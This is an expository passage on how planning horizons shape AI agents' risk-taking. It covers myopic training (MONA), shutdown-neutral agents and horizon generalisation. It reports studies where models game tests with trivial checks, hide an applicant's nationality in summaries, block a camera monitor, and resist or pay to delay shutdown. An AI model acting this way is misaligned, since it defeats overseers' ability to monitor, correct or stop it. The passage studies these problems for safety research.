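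A designer might address changes of mind with a filter on reconsideration that lets the agent reopen a plan only when something unexpected happens. With a window of two periods, such an agent plans in period 2 to claim Hutter's reward in period 3, keeps to the plan and gets 2/3. But the same rule would make the maintenance agent skip the services in periods 10, 11 and 12, because nothing unexpected would have prompted it to reconsider its plan.

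## How the length of the period changes what an agent does

The length of an evaluation period affects how much risk an agent takes, even if the agent never changes its mind. It also affects which long-term schemes can benefit the agent, so some researchers hope to make agents safer by limiting how far ahead they look.

### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1963 about a colleague who refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler explained answers like this by how often people add up their results. Someone who gives each dollar lost 2.5 times as much weight as a dollar gained would refuse the single bet, but would accept a hundred if they counted only the total.

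| Bets totalled together | Possible totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +200, −100 | ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 |
| 2 | +400, +100, −200 | ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25 |
| 3 | +600, +300, 0, −300 | +93.75 |

Two bets judged one at a time have a total value of −50, so someone who checks the result after every bet refuses both, while someone who checks only after the second accepts. Benartzi and Thaler used this to explain why investors demand such high returns on shares. Shares fall in many single years but seldom over twenty-year periods, so an investor who checks every year sees many losses.

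Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent. He proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse one bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse the hundred. They would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before it. The ninety-ninth bet is then effectively the last, so they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. For example, an agent with exponential utility and a = 0.005 would pay $1.65 to avoid one bet and $165 to avoid a hundred. The proof does not apply to the loss-averse person because they measure losses from the last time they checked, so checking less often changes what they value.

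A longer period can also reintroduce sunk costs. Suppose the person totals two bets and loses the first. Stopping now counts as −250. A second bet would leave them at +100 or −200 overall, and that gamble counts as −200, so they take it, though they would refuse it if starting afresh. By Doody's test, they are honouring a sunk cost. If they counted only the bets still to come, they would accept two bets at the start and then refuse the second, whether they had won or lost the first. An agent that values gains and losses equally has neither problem, since each bet is worth 50 to it however it groups them.

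### One choice, or the choices of every copy

A designer can also total outcomes over many copies of an agent. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should judge risks one choice at a time, as an individual user would, or over all the choices that a designer or regulator controls. In one of her cases, a rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. In the other, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car.

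| Choice | Average result, once | Average result over many repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 1 saved | 100 saved in 100 rescues |
| Uncertain rescue | 1.5 saved | 150 saved in 100 rescues |
| Stay in lane | 0.003 deaths | 300 deaths in 100,000 cases |
| Change lanes | 0.002 deaths | 200 deaths in 100,000 cases |

Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue and stay in their lane, and that neither choice is irrational or immoral. Yet over a hundred rescues, always choosing the uncertain one has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain one. Over 100,000 drives, changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250 deaths, while staying in lane has less than a 0.1% chance of causing fewer than 250.

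The case for judging each choice separately is that the agent acts for a user, and reasonable users disagree about risk. A designer could let users choose a setting, or have the agent adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude when it doesn't know theirs. Users are also closer to any harm than designers are, and may feel responsible for it. The case for judging the choices by their total is that the designer makes them all at once, so designing for individual caution will almost certainly lead to more deaths. But totalling gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and the machines will sometimes choose differently from a thoughtful person in the same position.

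Users can't settle the matter by agreeing on a common rule for everyone's benefit, as they might to prevent traffic jams. Thoma assumes that the outcomes are independent, so other people's cars taking risks doesn't make a cautious driver any safer. Samuelson's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply either, because the user and the designer are different people facing different choices.

The smaller the advantage, the more choices the designer needs before totalling becomes persuasive. If the uncertain rescue had a 34% chance of success, it would save slightly more people on average than the certain one. But over a hundred rescues it would do worse about 46% of the time, and reducing that figure to 1% would take roughly 27,000 rescues. Copies of a program can also share mistakes. If they all overestimate the chance of success and the true figure is 30%, a hundred uncertain rescues will save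 an average of only 90 people. More repetitions then make it more certain that the uncertain rescues will do worse, so a designer who relies on the total needs good evidence for the probabilities.

### Agents that can run out of resources

Counting more bets makes a loss-averse person bolder. For an agent that can go bankrupt, looking further ahead can have the opposite effect. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can never lose more than it has, so it experiences a reward R as the larger of R and −b. Its value-to-go under a given policy is

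v(b) = E[max(R, −b)] + Σ P(b′ | b) v(b′)

where the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first term encourages gambling, because somebody else bears any loss beyond b. The second encourages caution, because a bankrupt agent earns nothing later. With a short horizon, the agent has little future income to protect, so the first term can dominate.

In one of their examples, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10, so its average payoff is zero for someone who bears the full loss. The table gives the agent's average final budget if it plays as well as possible after the first round.

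| Rounds | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

In a single round, gold pays $11 or nothing, for an average of $5.50. Over ten rounds, an agent that starts with gold can finish with $20 if it wins and then takes silver, but half the time it loses in the first round and misses the income from the other nine.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried the game informally on five language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which reason at length before answering, chose gold first in the three-round game and silver first in the ten-round game. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, they switched to silver in the three-round game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length, chose silver in both games. The test was too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that better planning can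 make an agent gamble more when its losses have a limit.

A second example concerns an assistant whose budget is the user's patience.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average the agent experiences, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the agent gives the extreme answer because a loss of 100 can take only the 10 it has. It would prefer the moderate answer only if its budget were above 50. With a large enough budget, the agent always chooses the answer with the highest average reward, since no loss can bankrupt it. With a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to choose the answer most likely to avoid bankruptcy.

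In the paper's simulation, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation with the assistant's numbers gives a similar figure. An extreme answer usually adds 10 to the budget in one round, while asking for more detail takes ten rounds. The extreme answer saves about nine rounds, which are worth about 63 to an agent that will later earn 7 a round. But it has a 5% chance of ending the conversation, which reduces expected earnings by 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 for each remaining round. The expected loss exceeds the gain when more than about 180 rounds remain.

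### When the principal looks further ahead

A principal often has more to lose than the agent. If the extreme answer goes badly, the assistant's conversation ends, but the user still suffers the full loss of 100. A larger penalty for that outcome doesn't help, because an agent with a budget of 10 can lose only 10, whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the principal can use a bonus to steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. Asking for more detail meets this condition. With one round left, the agent would ask if the outcome of asking earned a bonus of more than 8. That would prevent the disaster, but the principal would have preferred the moderate answer. A bonus for satisfying the user wouldn't produce the moderate answer either, because the extreme answer is more likely to earn it.

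The principal may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for. Suppose the owner of the coin-playing agent cares about ten rounds, but the agent plans for only three and starts with gold. The owner then has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, the owner averages $10 instead of $11. The designer could add a residual value for staying in the game instead of extending the agent's horizon. After three rounds, a surviving agent can still earn $7 from silver in the remaining seven rounds. If the three-round agent counts this $7, playing silver throughout is worth $4 + $7 = $11, while starting with gold is worth ½ × ($13 + $7) = $10, so it starts with silver.

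### Why a short horizon might prevent long schemes

Some researchers want to keep the agent's horizon short because many of the things they fear from a powerful agent, such as secretly gathering resources or disabling its monitors, take effort now and bring benefits later. An agent that counts only two periods won't start the three-payment project, and for the same reason it won't start a three-period scheme against its owner. It may know how to carry out the scheme, but it would gain nothing within the two periods it counts.

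In 2020 Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed a theoretical agent on this principle. It maximises its reward within one episode, while it talks to a human operator in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent could persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but the operator would have to open the door first, and the agent would earn no reward after that. Its indifference to the outside world therefore depends on both its short horizon and the sealed room. The proof also requires that the agent doesn't come to believe mistakenly that its reward depends on events outside.

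A designer could instead make an agent prefer to shut down after a set time. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) think such a timer would help, but doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without giving up long tasks. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This resembles a one-period window plus an estimate of what comes after it. The estimate is based on the overseer's expectations, and the method doesn't correct it using the later results of the agent's actions.

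When three periods count, whether the agent starts the three-payment project depends on how much the overseer values its later benefit. The side job brings 4 now and 8 over the next two periods, so it is worth 12. The project's first payment costs 10, and an overseer who understands the project might value its later benefit at 30. Starting is then worth −10 + 30 = 20, so the agent starts. If the overseer values the later benefit at only 20, starting is worth 10 and the agent takes the side job. Likewise, the agent gets no credit for the first step of a harmful scheme unless the overseer thinks that step is useful.

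Farquhar and colleagues prove that the myopic agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The myopic agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better code.

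The second experiment used loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. Under MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, because the rewriting step got no credit for the later reward.

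The third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a small grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the run after the first block, but the agent could use one block to hide the hole from the camera and then push both in. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent did the intended task. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

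MONA depends on the overseer judging actions without seeing their results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model then went back to hiding the nationality in the summary, because approval rose when the copy used it. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

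### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Another proposal lets the agent plan far ahead but gives it no reason to influence how long it runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a whole run, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent might prefer a good one-hour run to a bad one, but it has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person choosing between jobs in Oslo and Lisbon.

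Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent acts as if it can't affect the chance of each length when the length is uncertain. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a sum. If two options could lead to the same set of lengths, the agent adds up each option's value at every length, without weighting by probability, and picks the larger total. Suppose the agent might stop after any number of periods from two to ten. Compared with the side job, the three-payment project loses 28 if the agent stops after two periods and gains 8 at each of the other eight lengths, for a total gain of 36. The agent therefore starts the project, while an agent with a two-period horizon would not. But the agent with the uncertain length won't give up any value to make a long run more likely.

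Training such an agent requires an unusual reward. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier runs. Each run's reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, i is the number of the run, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it a third time and 1.11 times for choosing the short one. Since it can't remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing between the lengths at random and then collecting as much as it can.

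In the main test from Thornley and colleagues' 2025 journal article, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. In this test, neutrality ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the agent chooses between the two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

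| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Reward for varying the length | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Cullen and colleagues later trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs not used in training. Neutrality fell to about 0.75, but usefulness was 11% to 18% higher than for networks trained with the ordinary reward, possibly because random choice reduced overfitting to the training grids.

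### What falls outside the period

An agent that gains nothing from events after its cut-off has no reason to cause a later disaster, but like the maintenance agent that skips its last services, it has no reason to prevent one either. The cut-off works like limited liability, since the agent keeps the gains made within the period and the owner bears any losses that come afterwards. In MONA, the overseer's approval can take later harms into account, but only those the overseer foresees. A short horizon can also encourage gambling if the agent has few resources left, so a designer who shortens it to prevent scheming should check what the agent will do when it is nearly out of money or time.

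Safety measures of this kind also prevent some useful work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder until the game was over, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA rules out good plans that people can't understand along with the bad ones. In January 2025 its developers advised against using it for the systems of the time, because they thought the dangers were still small enough to handle by monitoring.

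Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to Thornley's proposal. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and pressing the button makes 100 available. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 51, yet both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score is based only on the coins available in the run length the agent chose. The loss can be arbitrarily large. Thornley and colleagues say their method has little downside, but they mean that the agent takes about as long to train, while Thorstad is counting the coins it forgoes.

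How much this matters outside a gridworld depends on whether the agent can choose how long it runs. If its owner decides when to stop it, a neutral agent can still work well however long it runs. Neutrality hurts its performance more on tasks that require it to ask for extra time or keep itself running. The owner can recover some of that lost performance by granting extra time without being asked.

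Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the drawbacks. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. When instructed to allow it, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Thorstad notes that the resistance disappeared in later tests with clearer instructions, and that the task involved no serious harm. His argument is about whether people could stop an agent from causing an existential catastrophe, so it is less reassuring for an owner who wants to stop an agent from losing money or damaging files.

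### The horizon in training and the horizon a model learns

All these methods work by rewarding behaviour, and more than one horizon can produce the same behaviour. Suppose every training run lasts three periods and offers the three-payment project. An agent that counts three periods and one that counts thirty both start the project and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the shorter horizon. The designer has to include choices that the two agents would make differently. For instance, an agent in the last period could pay 4 for a gain of 50 that arrives after the run ends. An agent with the longer horizon would pay, lose 4 in measured reward, and gradually learn not to.

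Even then, a model may have learned long-term aims elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. Their method removes an incentive to plan harmful schemes over several steps, but the model might still plan them for other reasons.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a formal version of this worry in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Suppose shutting down is best under one of these functions in an unfamiliar situation. If we swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, we get another of these functions, under which shutting down is not best if γ is close enough to 1. The more such states there are, the more of these functions make avoiding shutdown best.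 Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely, because models generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is probably right, but a designer still doesn't know which horizon a particular model has learned.

Thornley and colleagues hope that neutrality will carry over to new situations better than a full set of human values would, because it is simpler. The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a direct test. The researchers trained two small language models on choices between runs of known length, then gave them choices in which the length was uncertain and they could pay to change the odds. In one, a model was writing a speech:

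| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

In these questions, delaying shutdown raises the average score but lowers the score at each length, so a neutral agent should never choose it. Training reduced the average probability of choosing delay from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions on which delay was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. Both models would therefore be almost completely neutral if they always gave their most likely answer, but if they sampled answers according to their probabilities, as in many applications, Qwen would still choose delay about 30% of the time.
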